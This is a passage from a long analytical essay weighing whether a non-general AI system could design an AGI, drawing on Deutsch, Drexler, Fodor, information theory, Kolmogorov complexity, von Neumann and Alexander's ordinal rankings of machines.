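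Deutsch (2019) writes in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that every improvement in chess programs since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 has come from confining the program's attention more narrowly to branches likely to reach a fixed goal. An AGI, he argues, would have to be free to change the goal, for instance by going for an interesting position instead of a winning one, or by inventing another game. On this account, engineers have improved AI by restricting the freedom an AGI needs. Siskin, in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, summarizes part of one of Deutsch's talks as "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI." In the full version of his *Aeon Magazine* essay, Deutsch also compared hoping to build an AGI before understanding how one works to hoping that a tall enough skyscraper will take off.

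Together, these claims form an argument for the premise. Designing an AGI takes a new explanation of what general intelligence is, and only a universal explainer can create new explanations. So only a universal explainer, meaning a person or an AGI, can design an AGI.

The dark matter example supports this argument less than it seems to. Nobody can list the proofs of an unproved theorem in advance either, but a proof checker can verify one once it is found. A program could likewise compare proposed explanations of dark matter with astronomers' measurements. Deutsch would answer that explanations have no criterion of truth and that a thinker revises the objective during the search. This is a fair reply about dark matter, since many bad theories can fit the same data. About AGI, he argues more specifically that the obvious test is conversation, which needs a judge who can already think. A search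 that depends on such a judge needs people until it succeeds. But a search can also use partial tests that need no such judge, such as the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3.

It is also unclear whether people must explain general intelligence before they can build it. They built language models without a theory of why they would work as well as they do. Deutsch can reply that this is why language models are not AGIs. He may be right, but that reply assumes that AGI requires an explanation, which is the point in dispute. He also accepts that evolution, which works without explanations, produced thinking beings.

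Deutsch still thinks well of language models. In a September 2025 podcast interview, Sana's *David Deutsch*, he estimates that they let him write about twice as fast, and he expects AI to speed up progress as printing and the internet did. He says they are going in a great direction, but one that is "almost the opposite" of the direction of AGI. Asked what a sign of AGI would be, he says it would be a book or paper by somebody who had worked out what general intelligence is, rather than something in the machine.

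Yet Deutsch has also said what would change his mind. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked him about a future GPT-8 that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. November's machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis falls short of Altman's test if VentureBeat is right that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. But Deutsch can't dismiss the proof just because it is mathematics, since he told Naval that we create knowledge in mathematics the same way as in physics or psychology. If a machine came up with the strategies too, then under his own account, that would be hard to distinguish from creativity.

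### All or nothing, or more or less

The second step of the argument, that only a universal explainer can create new explanations, assumes that nothing has this ability to a limited degree. Patel challenged this with the example of a cat that gets through a door by climbing onto a countertop and jumping on the handle, though it has never seen another cat do so. This looks like guessing and testing, and so like limited creativity. Deutsch replied that genes can hold very sophisticated programs for coping with new surroundings. A wolf chasing a rabbit weaves through a pattern of trees that no wolf has seen before. The wolf isn't creative, he said, because any other wolf with that program would do the same in its place.

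This criterion doesn't work as it stands. Deutsch himself says that an AGI could be a deterministic program. Two copies in the same circumstances would then do the same thing, yet he would still count both as creative. Perhaps he means that wolves get the relevant knowledge from their genes, while people create theirs during their lives. That distinction is clearer, but it makes creativity depend on where an animal's knowledge came from, which we can't learn by watching a single animal. It also allows for mixtures, since an animal might inherit most of what it knows and work out the rest.

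People who disagree with Deutsch about nearly everything else also hold that generality is all or nothing. Deutsch thinks an AGI would be about as dangerous as a person, whereas *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, an essay from the online forum LessWrong, defends the view that AGI will kill us all unless somebody first works out how to give it the right values. The essay traces this view to the belief that "the general-intelligence property is binary". It lists Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and John Wentworth among those who take the hard line, and Paul Christiano and the staff of the major AI laboratories among those who don't. On the hard line, systems short of AGI are useless for intellectual progress, so they couldn't design an AGI or even help much with making one safe.

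The essay's main analogy is with Turing-completeness. A set of rules is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. A set of rules either has this property or lacks it, and even simple rules can have it. The essay claims that human thought has a similar property, the ability to model any mathematical object. When there is too much detail, we bundle it into larger units, as when we treat a mass of traders as a market. The essay argues that any creature living in a world too big to fit in its head needs this ability, because it can't know in advance what rules the next kind of unit will follow.

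The analogy concerns what happens without limits, but real minds are finite. Good estimated that a person can't learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, or about one every two and a half waking minutes for seventy years. By that estimate, no one could learn an explanation with twenty million indispensable parts. Deutsch's remedy is to add memory, and the forum essay's is pen and paper, but a clerk who spends years working through a calculation line by line may have no idea what the answer means. If outside memory counts for people, it should also count for machines. The analogy also proves too little about intelligence, because a chess engine is narrow even though the computer running it is Turing-complete, given enough memory. So it remains open whether intelligence has a sharp threshold like those in computation.

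The essay is more useful on why language models are hard to classify. Told that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asked for 3 plus vulpnftj, a model answers 2, though it has presumably never seen the word used as a variable. The essay proposes that training gave the model a template for arithmetic with a blank for the variable's name, and that much more abstract templates account for its philosophy and literary criticism. If so, a model can fill in blanks indefinitely but never makes a new template. This claim is more useful to the bootstrapping argument than "language models aren't general" because it specifies which ability is missing. It is also hard to test, because the templates cover nearly every idea people have had. The essay concedes that outsiders would find it very difficult to tell a weak general intelligence from a system with no general intelligence.

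Many people, however, talk about generality as a matter of degree. Good's scale from lizard to Newton is an early example. When an interviewer for the World Economic Forum asked whether chatbots were already general intelligence to some degree, Benjamin Larsen, who leads its council on AGI, replied that you could say so. If generality does come in degrees, the premise has to specify how general the designer must be. Perhaps a system with most of the human range could design one with slightly more, and after a few rounds some people would call the result AGI.

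Even if Deutsch and the forum essay are right that there is nothing in between, the premise doesn't follow, because something that lacks an all-or-nothing property can produce something that has it. For example, in a row of cells that are each 0 or 1, a rule can update each cell according to its own value and its two neighbors'. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such rules. One of them, Rule 110, is Turing-complete. A program that only prints the numbers from 0 to 255 therefore prints the number of a Turing-complete rule. Recognition is again the hard part, since it took a mathematician to prove which rule it was, but the sharp threshold didn't prevent the simple program from producing it.

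Even if the threshold for generality is sharp, a non-general system could be close to it. Deutsch argues in the Oxford Martin School version of his essay that the information needed for human thought must lie in the relatively tiny number of differences between human and chimpanzee DNA, so it is plausible that "just a single idea" separates us from AGI. This inference is shaky, because if thought has four ingredients and chimpanzees have three, the fourth may be small but useless without the others. Still, anyone who accepts it has less reason to think that a non-general system is far from the threshold.

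### Turing's atomic pile

Turing (1950) described a threshold of another kind by comparing minds to atomic piles, which were early nuclear reactors. A neutron that enters a pile may split an atom, which releases more neutrons, which may split more atoms. In a small pile the disturbance dies out, but in a large enough pile it grows until it destroys the pile. Turing suggested that most human minds are "subcritical", meaning that an idea put to one of them produces on average less than one idea in reply. A smallish proportion are supercritical and may turn the idea into a whole theory. Animals' minds seemed to him "very definitely subcritical". He then asked whether a machine could be supercritical.

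Let k be the average number of new ideas that each idea prompts. If k is below 1, a single idea leads to an average of 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) ideas, including the first. That makes 2 ideas when k is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Once k reaches 1, the sum grows without limit. At k = 1.1, the fiftieth generation alone contains about 117 ideas. A smooth rise in k can therefore produce an abrupt change in the outcome, so people who see differences of degree and people who see a threshold may be describing the same thing.

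Turing's threshold is hard to reconcile with Deutsch's view because it divides people into two groups, while Deutsch holds that everyone without serious brain damage is a universal explainer. Patel pointed out to him that more than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level of a literacy survey, and Deutsch replied that they could learn quantum computing if their culture and interests were different. If most people are subcritical in Turing's sense and people in general can design an AGI, then not every designer has to be supercritical.

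A weakness of the comparison is that ideas, unlike neutrons, vary in quality. A language model that reads its own output can go on writing forever, so it is already supercritical if every sentence counts as an idea. It makes more sense to count only ideas worth keeping. Suppose a system responds to each good idea with twenty proposals, of which 4% are good on average, and can tell which ones are good. Then k is 0.8, and one good idea leads to an average of five in total, including itself. If the share of good proposals rises to 6%, k is 1.2 and the process can go on indefinitely. The bootstrapping argument could be restated as the claim that k is below 1 for non-general systems, but supporting that claim would require evidence about k. Even a subcritical system might produce an AGI if few ideas remained to be found, or if something outside the system kept supplying new ones.

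Turing didn't offer any of this as proof. He called the passage one of his "recitations tending to produce belief".

### Drexler's division of labor

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes a model of AI in which generality arises from combining systems that are not general individually. He starts from the observation that AI research consists of tasks, and that AI can automate tasks. He lists task selection, system design, training, testing, deployment, feedback from use, and upgrades. A specialized system, which he calls a service, could do each of these.

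Drexler holds that improving an AI system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task. To build a program that reads X-rays, for example, one service could propose a network layout, another collect scans, a third run the training and a fourth look for errors. None of them needs the others' knowledge or the ability to read an X-ray. Once the services can improve one another, AI development speeds up without any single machine that rewrites its own code. The collection grows to cover nearly every task people want done, and it can include "the service of developing new services, both narrow and broad". Drexler calls this arrangement Comprehensive AI Services.

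He doubts that anyone with such a collection would have a good reason to build an AGI that acts as an independent agent, but he thinks the services could make it easier to build a dangerous one. This is a respectable model of how specialized services might design an AGI together. If it is workable, the premise is false of the individual services.

Deutsch's objection, in his 2019 essay, that giving AIs "more and more predetermined functionalities" will not add up to generality applies to a fixed set of programs, but Drexler's collection is supposed to build functions that nobody put there. The harder problem is who or what divides up the work. Splitting the job of making an X-ray reader into parts is easy because people have done it many times. If AGI requires an idea that nobody has had, no one yet has a list of its parts. People might supply the list, and Drexler does expect human goals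 to guide the process, but then the services are tools of the kind in claim (a). Or one of the services might be good at dividing up unfamiliar problems, in which case it would seem to be general already. But dividing up problems could also turn out to be a specialized skill that doesn't require general intelligence. Many managers organize work that they couldn't do themselves, although so far they have all been humans, who have general intelligence.

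Drexler thinks the collection itself is general. His report is subtitled *Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence*, and he equates general intelligence with the general ability to develop new capabilities. By that standard, a defender of the premise can reply that a general intelligence did design the AGI, because the collection as a whole designed it rather than any single service.

### True by definition

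This defense makes the premise that only a general intelligence can design an AGI true by definition. If a collection of narrow programs counts as general as soon as it designs an AGI, so would anything else that designed one, including a chess engine. An AI laboratory couldn't then use the premise to predict whether next year's system could design an AGI, because nobody would know whether the system was general until it had succeeded or failed.

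The alternative is to define "general" without mentioning the design of AGI, which makes the premise a claim about the world that might be wrong. A machine might produce a working design for an AGI but be unable to remember yesterday's conversation, follow a joke or learn a card game. It would not be an AGI by the ordinary definition, since it would lack much of the range of human abilities. Such a machine would refute the premise, and nobody has shown that it is impossible.

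The ordinary definition makes these two readings easy to confuse. Designing an AGI is presumably within the human range, so a machine with the full range could do it. Good's argument makes the same inference, from all activities to one. This makes the premise seem partly proved, but a machine that can design an AGI need not be able to do everything else humans can do.

Deutsch can avoid this problem, as most defenders cannot, because he defines generality as the power to create new explanations. If that power is all or nothing, and if designing an AGI takes a new explanation, then whatever designs one has the power. This claim has substance, but it is hard to tell beforehand which systems have the power. Deutsch expects that any testing during the creation of an AGI risks being counterproductive, and thinks we will know an AGI when we see one. Without a theory of general intelligence, that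 leaves only a system's achievements as evidence, and if the achievement is designing an AGI, the claim again predicts nothing. If his answer to Altman is taken as a test, however, the claim makes a prediction that could be shown to be false, namely that no system will design an AGI unless it could also choose a problem as deep as quantum gravity, solve it and explain the choice.

### A test that could go either way

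An independent test of generality would have to leave out AI research and anything that closely resembles it. The examiners would have to set the pass mark before the system tried to design an AGI, so that they couldn't adjust it to fit the result. They would also have to test the whole system that does the designing. If that system is a thousand services with shared notes, they would have to test the services together rather than score one alone.

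The ten human abilities that Hendrycks, Song and colleagues scored would be a reasonable start, minus any items too close to programming. The test also needs problems that a system can't solve from memory. For this reason, Good proposed in 1965 that the back-row pieces be shuffled before each game of chess. With the two bishops on opposite colors, that gives 1,440 essentially distinct starting positions, too many for "mere parrot learning of the openings". This method tests only chess, so the examiners would want to vary the problems in a similar way in many other fields. Researchers are still working out how to build such tests, a question the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026).

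A system that failed such a test and still designed an AGI would refute the premise. One that passed and designed an AGI would support the premise only weakly, because developers tend to improve all of a system's abilities at once, so breadth and research skill would probably rise together even if neither depended on the other.

An experiment could test the premise that designing a general intelligence takes general intelligence. Developers could train a series of models with the same amount of computing power and the same material on mathematics, programming and AI, varying only the amount of material on other subjects. The narrowest models would be trained on nothing about history, cooking or human relationships. If skill at open-ended AI research fell steadily as other subjects were removed, that would be evidence that designing minds draws on the whole range of subjects. If the narrowest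 models did the research as well as the broadest, a defender of the premise would have to explain what general intelligence was contributing.

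## Whether a maker can produce something more powerful than itself

Even if a designer doesn't need general intelligence, it might face another limit. Several people have tried to make precise the old intuition that nothing can give what it does not have. They compare makers with products by the ideas a system can express, the information it holds, the length of its shortest description, or the mathematics it can prove. If a product could never rank above its maker on one of these scales, and every AGI ranked above every non-general system on that scale, this would provide the invariant that the bootstrapping argument depends on.

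### Ideas a learner cannot yet state

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1975 that nobody can learn a language more expressive than one they already have. Suppose a psychologist shows a child some cards and tells her which ones are "flurgs". She guesses that flurgs are the green cards, then the square ones, then the green squares, which fits every card. She has learned a new word, but she could test the last guess only because she could already think of a card as green and square. Fodor thought all concept learning had to work like this. As *Fodor on concepts* (2013) explains, evidence can help a learner choose among hypotheses, but it doesn't supply them.

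The argument is stronger when the new idea isn't a combination of old ones. A learner whose language contains only names, simple descriptions, "and", "or" and "not" can say that 2 is even and 4 is even, but not that every number has a successor, because that would take an infinitely long sentence. The learner therefore can't test a hypothesis about what "every" means. Fodor accepted the consequence that our basic concepts must be innate.

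Licato and Bringsjord, of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, apply Fodor's argument to AI. A machine with human-level abilities would have to learn new concepts, so the natural plan is to build one that develops as a child does. They write that this plan is "flat-out impossible" if Fodor is right.

The psychologist Susan Carey thinks children do what Fodor ruled out. In *Precis of the origin of concepts* (2011), she argues that they start with some innate concepts and build more powerful systems of thought through a process she calls Quinian bootstrapping. Her best-known example is counting. A two-year-old can recite "one, two, three, four, five" without knowing what the words mean. She slowly learns what the first few mean by matching them to small groups of objects. Then she notices that each next word in the list goes with one more object, and she extends the pattern to the words she had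 only memorized. She now has a concept of seven, which neither the list nor the small groups gave her. In *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (2014), Carey calls the results of such learning new primitives, meaning concepts that the learner could not have defined using her old ones.

Georges Rey objects in *Innate and Learned* (2014) that a child must understand an analogy before she can use it. To see that the next word goes with one more object, she must already be able to think "next" and "one more". Bootstrapping might then explain how a concept comes to show up in her behavior, but not how she got the power to express it. Shea's *Acquiring a new concept is not explicable-by-content* (2011) suggests that Carey escapes by dropping one of Fodor's tacit assumptions. Judging by the title, the assumption seems to be that psychologists must explain a new concept as something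 the learner reasoned her way to from the content of her old ones.

Another reply is to accept that people learn concepts by testing hypotheses, but question whether this is circular. Fodor's argument assumes that anyone who does something was already able to do it. Deigan (2022), in *Don't trust Fodor's guide in Monte Carlo*, points out that this is false when people succeed by luck, as when a beginner hits the bullseye. Many cognitive scientists think that minds generate hypotheses partly by random sampling. If so, a learner could form by luck a hypothesis she was unable to form at will, and keep it if it passes the test. She could acquire a new concept this way, but this doesn't obviously increase what she can express, since random sampling may only recombine parts she already had.

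A machine that writes software may not need more expressive power than it already has. An ordinary programming language such as Python is Turing-complete, so with enough memory it can express any computation that any other language can. If an AGI can be a program at all, it can be written in Python, so no limit on expressive power rules it out for a system that writes Python. Such limits do apply to weaker systems, such as circuits of "and" and "or" gates, which can never compute "not". *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (2025) also draws on universal computation in its answer to Fodor, and concludes that people do, in an important sense, learn new concepts.

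A defender of the bootstrapping argument could answer that Python can express the design but the model writing the Python lacks the concepts to think about it. That may be so, but it would make the model unlikely to write the right program, not unable to express it. Fodor's argument also applies to people. If he was right, human expressive power has not grown since the Stone Age, yet people have gone from hand axes to quantum mechanics. A fixed stock of basic concepts evidently leaves a lot of room for invention.

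### Getting the suit from the color

Eric Holloway's argument from information rests on a theorem about mutual information, written I(X;Y), which measures how much learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. Suppose X is the suit of a card drawn from a full pack. The four suits are equally likely, so specifying one takes two bits. If you learn only the card's color, Y, two suits remain, and specifying one of them takes one bit. Learning the color has reduced the uncertainty from two bits to one, so I(X;Y) is one bit.

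Now suppose a computer processes the friend's report and produces an output, Z, without any other access to the card. This is a chain, X → Y → Z, in which anything Z reveals about the suit has to come through Y. The data processing inequality states that in any such chain,

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

However clever the program is, it can't work out the suit from the color.

In his Mind Matters essay, Holloway treats AI as the processing and the dataset as Y. On this view, an AI can lose information but never add any, so "in order to increase information, we must increase data". He then supposes that the data are unlimited, which leaves processing speed as the bottleneck. Speed depends on the number of transistors on a chip, and transistors can't shrink forever. He concludes that "unlimited self-improving AI is impossible".

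The first half of this argument comes from information theory, but the second is a forecast about computer chips, supported by the claim that AI's basic techniques had hardly changed since the 1970s. Even if the forecast is right, the maximum speed could be well above what an AGI needs. Holloway was arguing against endless self-improvement and, as with the bootstrap fallacy, that is a separate matter from reaching AGI.

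The first half holds for a sealed system. A model that receives nothing from outside can't discover the result of an experiment nobody has performed, unless the result follows from what it already has. If designing an AGI requires facts about the world missing from the model's data, rereading its notes won't provide them. But a system that runs experiments isn't sealed. In the card example, it can turn the card over and get the second bit. The inequality still holds for the old chain, but the system now has a source of information about X that doesn't pass through Y. Holloway's remark about increasing the data allows for this.

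A designer also needs many things that don't count as information in Holloway's sense. The trillionth digit of π is a fixed number, so a reasoner with unlimited time has no uncertainty about it, and learning it supplies zero bits. Anyone else has to calculate it or look it up. A proof checker's verdict also adds no information, because it follows from the proof and the rules of logic, yet it can stop a system from building on a mistake. How a proposed AI program would behave in a fully specified test can also be calculated, although the calculation might be enormous.

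### What computation can add

The theorem does not account for how much computation a process takes. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason the theorem seems to contradict experience. One of its examples is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its developers gave it the rules and a learning procedure, both simple to describe, but no human games. The trained network takes up megabytes and plays better than any person, yet by the classical measures it contains almost no information beyond the short program that produced it.

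Finzi and colleagues propose a measure for observers who have limited time. Take some data X and consider every program that can predict X within a time limit T. Choose the program P that minimizes the sum

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to specify the data given the program's predictions. The length of the selected program is the data's *epiplexity*, the amount of structure that an observer with this much time can extract. The second term measures what still looks random to that observer. A page of repeated letters scores low on both. A page of random letters has low epiplexity and high randomness, because it has no pattern to learn or use for prediction. A page of working computer code has higher epiplexity than either.

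On this measure, a fixed procedure can create information. Finzi and colleagues showed this with the rows of 0-or-1 cells described in the previous section. They started with random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. With Rule 15, the models soon learned to predict perfectly. With Rule 30, they made no progress, because the output was effectively random to them. With Rule 54, they kept improving slowly as they trained, and the data had high epiplexity, although this rule, like the other two, takes only eight bits to specify.

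Another of their experiments bears more directly on whether a product can have an ability that its source lacks. A program made up a table of probabilities for which of eight symbols would follow which, then used it to generate a sequence of 512 symbols. The researchers gave a model the sequence and part of the table. The model learned to use the part it could see and to estimate the hidden part from the sequence. The program never estimated anything because it had the whole table. Finzi and colleagues compare this to a murder mystery. The author can choose the murderer first and then plant the clues, but a reader who wants to predict who it is has to work it out from the clues.

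These experiments refute the simple claim that a model can't contain more than the process that produced its data, but they don't show that the extra structure will be useful. Epiplexity measures how much there is to learn, and a model might learn a lot about colliding patterns of cells that has no bearing on designing an AGI. The proofs are also weaker than the experiments. Finzi and colleagues prove that a fixed procedure can create a lot of apparent randomness. For structure, they prove only that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, and this assumes a widely believed conjecture from cryptography. They think there is probably no fixed limit on how much larger the best model can be than the program that generated the data, but they haven't proved it.

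### The shortest description

A maker and its product can also be compared by length. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. A million zeros have low complexity, because a program can print them with a short loop. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because the program has to list them. If a program f turns x into f(x), then

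K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c,

where c is a fixed overhead. The reason is simple. One way to print f(x) is to print x and then run f on it, so the shortest way can't be longer than that.

If an AI system designs an AGI, the design's complexity, meaning the length of its shortest description, can't be much greater than that of the system and all its data combined. The limit is stricter for a sealed system that follows fixed rules and takes its own outputs as inputs, because its starting state and the number of rounds completely determine the result. Since 30 bits are enough to count to a billion, a billion rounds can raise the complexity by only about 30 bits, plus a small overhead. Complexity therefore barely rises however long the system runs, which is close to the invariant that the bootstrapping argument needs.

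But the limit matters only if an AGI needs a longer description than its maker and data can supply. Turing estimated that an adult mind would need about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. A language model with a trillion adjustable numbers, stored at eight bits each, takes up 8,000 times as much. The model's shortest description could be far shorter than its file, and Turing's figure was a guess, but there is no obvious shortage. The requirement could even be very low. The complexity of AlphaZero's network is at most that of the short program that trained it, plus any random numbers the program used and a small overhead. If an AGI could also grow from a short program given enough computing time, even a small maker would be complex enough.

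Anyone who claims that an AGI must be more complex than its maker would find this hard to prove. The complexity of a string is the length of its shortest description. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that for any fixed set of axioms, there is a limit such that nobody can use those axioms to prove that a particular string's complexity exceeds it, even though nearly all long strings do exceed it. According to Finzi and colleagues, this limit is often no more than a few thousand bits. So even if we had a finished AGI, nobody could prove from such axioms that its shortest description was longer than that of an ordinary-sized language model.

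Kolmogorov complexity is also a poor measure of power. A short program can print a string far more complex than itself by recording a billion coin flips, but the string is useless. A program that prints every possible program is very short, even though its output includes an AGI.

### Von Neumann's threshold

John von Neumann wanted to measure what a machine can do rather than the length of its description. He called this "complication" and discussed it in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949. Arthur Burks edited the lectures after von Neumann's death, and they appear in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966).

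Von Neumann noticed that two opposite claims about complication both seem obvious. One is that a maker must always be more complicated than its product, as a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. A machine that builds another needs a complete description of it as well as instructions for putting it together. The other is that a maker can produce something at least as complicated as itself, because living things do this when they reproduce, and over many generations their descendants have become much more complicated.

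To see how both could be true, he imagined machines floating among a large supply of simple parts, such as rigid bars, switches and artificial muscles. His design has three components. A builds any machine X from a coded description, which he wrote as φ(X). B copies descriptions. C controls the other two:

1. C makes B produce two copies of φ(X).
2. C makes A build X, which uses up one copy.
3. C attaches the other copy to X and releases them.

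Now let X be A + B + C. The machine builds another A + B + C and gives it a copy of its own description, so it has reproduced. None of the three components can reproduce alone. B can copy the description without interpreting it, so the description doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on.

The description can also include an extra device, D. Then A + B + C, given φ(A + B + C + D), builds A + B + C + D, which is more complicated than the machine that built it. If the part of the description that covers D changes at random, later generations inherit the change, much as organisms inherit mutations.

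Von Neumann concluded that machines below a critical size can only make simpler machines, while any machine above it can make something more complicated than itself, and the process can become "explosive". He guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts, but said he had no good estimate. He also acknowledged, "We do not now know what complication is, or how to measure it".

Von Neumann's construction shows that a maker needn't be more complicated than what it makes, but it gives less support to the explosion. The description of D is already attached to the machine that builds it, so building D produces a more complicated machine without adding information, as the inequality for Kolmogorov complexity requires. Something still has to write the description of a useful D. Random changes can occasionally do so, but most will be useless or harmful, and von Neumann's machine has no mechanism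 for selecting the good ones.

No part of von Neumann's construction thinks, which is its most encouraging feature for the idea that a non-general intelligence could design a general one. C only turns the other two components on and off and connects or disconnects parts, so passing von Neumann's threshold doesn't require general intelligence. Hall suggests that a mind might contain a similar "concept constructor", which could keep adding to its own abilities as a young animal grows by eating. A small animal takes smaller bites, but given time it could eat all the same food as a larger one. Hall presents this as an analogy, and it has a limit, since building a machine from a finished description is much easier than thinking of the description.

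### A ranking by mathematical knowledge

The closest thing to a theorem that makers outrank their products comes from Samuel Allen Alexander, a mathematician at the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) ranks machines using ordinals, which are numbers for positions in a line that can go on past infinity. The ordinals start with 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The first ordinal after all of these is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, and then, after all of those, ω·2. There is always a next ordinal, so you can go up forever, but any series of steps down must end. For example, any step down from ω lands on an ordinary number, perhaps five million, and from there at most five million steps remain.

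Alexander connects ordinals to programs that print programs. A program that prints nothing has rank 0. A program that prints only that program has rank 1, and one that prints only the rank-1 program has rank 2. A short program that loops forever, printing one program of each finite rank, has rank ω. In general, a program has a rank if everything it prints is a program with a rank, and its rank is the smallest ordinal greater than all of theirs. Writing a program with a rank much higher than ω takes some ingenuity, because one has to spot the pattern in the programs so far and write one that goes beyond them all.

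To measure a machine, imagine that someone shuts it in an empty room and tells it to spend eternity listing every program that it knows to be in the family. Its score is the smallest ordinal above all the ranks on its list. Alexander proves that if a machine X knows the code of a machine Y, and also knows that Y is truthful, meaning that everything Y knows is true, then X has a higher score than Y. The proof is short:

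1. Using Y's code, X writes a program P that prints whatever Y would list.
2. X knows that Y is truthful, so X knows that everything P prints is in the family.
3. X therefore knows that P is in the family too.
4. P's rank is the smallest ordinal above everything on Y's list, which is exactly Y's score.
5. X's score is above the rank of every program that X knows to be in the family, including P. So X's score is higher than Y's.

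X only has to reason about Y's code, not run it, so the proof still works if Y is far too slow or too large for X to simulate.

Alexander argues that a machine that designs another presumably knows the new machine's code and wants the new machine to be truthful. If the designer succeeds and knows it, the new machine has a lower score than the designer. A machine that the new one designs in the same way has a lower score still, and because the scores are ordinals, which can't decrease forever, the line must eventually end. In 2019 he wrote that this seems to "disprove, or at least severely limit" the possibility of an intelligence explosion, though he allowed that one might still happen if designers collaborate.

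The theorem is correct, but its score measures something quite different from generality. The theorem applies to any idealized machine that knows a basic rule about the family of programs, including one that can only prove theorems. Such a machine could score higher than an AGI if it started from stronger mathematical axioms. So even if every maker had to score higher than its product, a non-general system could still make an AGI.

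The scores also depend on what a machine would know if it could deduce perfectly forever, so they ignore speed and practical skill. Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, accepts that a creation could be faster than its creator and better at solving real-world problems, and that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name than "intelligence" for what he measures. A creation could also score slightly lower than its creator and still be an AGI.

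### Two ways around the theorem

The theorem applies only if the maker knows its creation's code and also knows that the creation is truthful, and it may well not know that. Someone can write every line of a program and still not know whether it will ever stop. This contradicts a remark by Kurt Gödel, quoted by Alexander, that a creator necessarily knows all the properties of his creatures because they have only the ones he gave them.

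In the simplest case, a machine prints an exact copy of itself, which has the same score. This isn't a counterexample, because a result by William Reinhardt implies that an idealized machine of this kind can't know both its own code and its own truthfulness. The machine knows the copy's code, so it can't know that the copy is truthful.

A machine can also do better than copy itself. Suppose X gives its copy one additional assumption, that a certain program belongs to the family, and suppose this program outranks every program X knows about. If the assumption is true and the copy reasons correctly, the copy is truthful and has a higher score than X. If the assumption is false, the copy believes something false. X can't prove whether the assumption is true, although it might have good evidence. A designer that accepts only successors it can prove truthful is therefore limited to lower scores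 than one willing to take risks can reach. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that AI systems will improve themselves only in ways they can prove safe.

Choosing at random doesn't help by itself. If X draws Y from a set of candidates and knows that Y will be truthful, X must know that every candidate is truthful. X then outranks all of them, including Y.

Language models are far from meeting the theorem's conditions. Developers have a model's code, as a file of billions of numbers, but they can't prove that everything the model believes is true, and they can be fairly sure that some of it is false.

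The other way to get around the theorem is collaboration. In Alexander's 2020 paper, machines X and X′ each write part of a new machine, Y, and hide that part from the other. If they trust each other, both can trust Y. But because neither knows all of Y's code, the proof no longer works for either of them, and Y may have a higher score than both. The paper's title refers to Charles Darwin and Andrew Knight's principle that no organism fertilizes itself forever without an occasional cross with another individual.

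Secrecy may not be enough if the two collaborators have the same origin. If a single machine, X₀, made both X and X′, and could infer from them Y's code and that Y is truthful, then X₀ outranks Y, however carefully X and X′ kept their secrets. Two copies of one model that hide their work from each other might therefore gain less than two systems with independent origins. Large software projects already have many authors, none of whom has read all the code, but usually because they lack the time, not because the code is kept from them. Alexander's machines have unlimited time, so they could read all the code unless it was kept secret.

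## Evolution and training as makers without general intelligence

Natural selection has no general intelligence, yet over about four billion years it led from single cells to humans, who can prove theorems. It can't plan, learn a card game or represent a goal. It needs only living things that copy themselves imperfectly and differ in how many of their copies survive to reproduce.

Anyone who accepts that people evolved without guidance must reject the strongest version of the bootstrapping argument, which is that only a general intelligence can give rise to another. But it doesn't follow that every process without general intelligence could produce one, and evolution isn't direct evidence about whether a narrow AI could do so within a human lifetime. Natural selection is an example of (c), the blind process, and not of design in the sense of claim (b), because it had no ideas about what it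 was making.

Evolution also takes in information from outside the genes, so it isn't the kind of sealed system that premise (2) describes. Each generation is the input to the next, but famines, parasites and predators determine which of its members reproduce. A defender of the argument can therefore accept the full account of human evolution and still hold that a machine working only on its own outputs would make no progress.

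### Why evolution did not stall

Hall thinks evolution's success is more puzzling than it looks. AM and Eurisko, learning programs that started well and then stalled, searched for useful structures and built on the ones they found. But each addition increases the number of possible next structures. DNA has a four-letter alphabet, so a genome of n letters has 4ⁿ possible versions, and doubling its length squares that number. By this reasoning, evolution "should have run out of steam, like AM, with unicellular life". It didn't, so Hall infers that something keeps narrowing the search as organisms become more complex.

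In 1969, the computer scientist John McCarthy was puzzled that small genetic changes could produce so many interesting changes in an animal. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) describes a possible mechanism. If selection repeatedly favors changes in certain directions, the underlying code may reorganize so that random mutations tend to produce changes in those directions. Clune and his colleagues saw something like this when they evolved networks that encode pictures while people kept changing the goal. A random change to the code for a face might enlarge both eyes or turn a smile into a frown, and was less likely to scramble the picture. If genomes work in a similar way, random mutations are more likely to cause some changes in the body than others.

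The evidence for this mechanism is mixed. People chose the goals in the picture experiment. In another study, networks bred for novel behavior were no faster at adapting to new tasks, although Clune's hypothesis suggested they would be. Mutation and selection aren't enough by themselves, either. Hall noted in 2007 that genetic programming, in which computer programs mutate and compete, had reached the same limit as AM.

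### What it would cost to run evolution again

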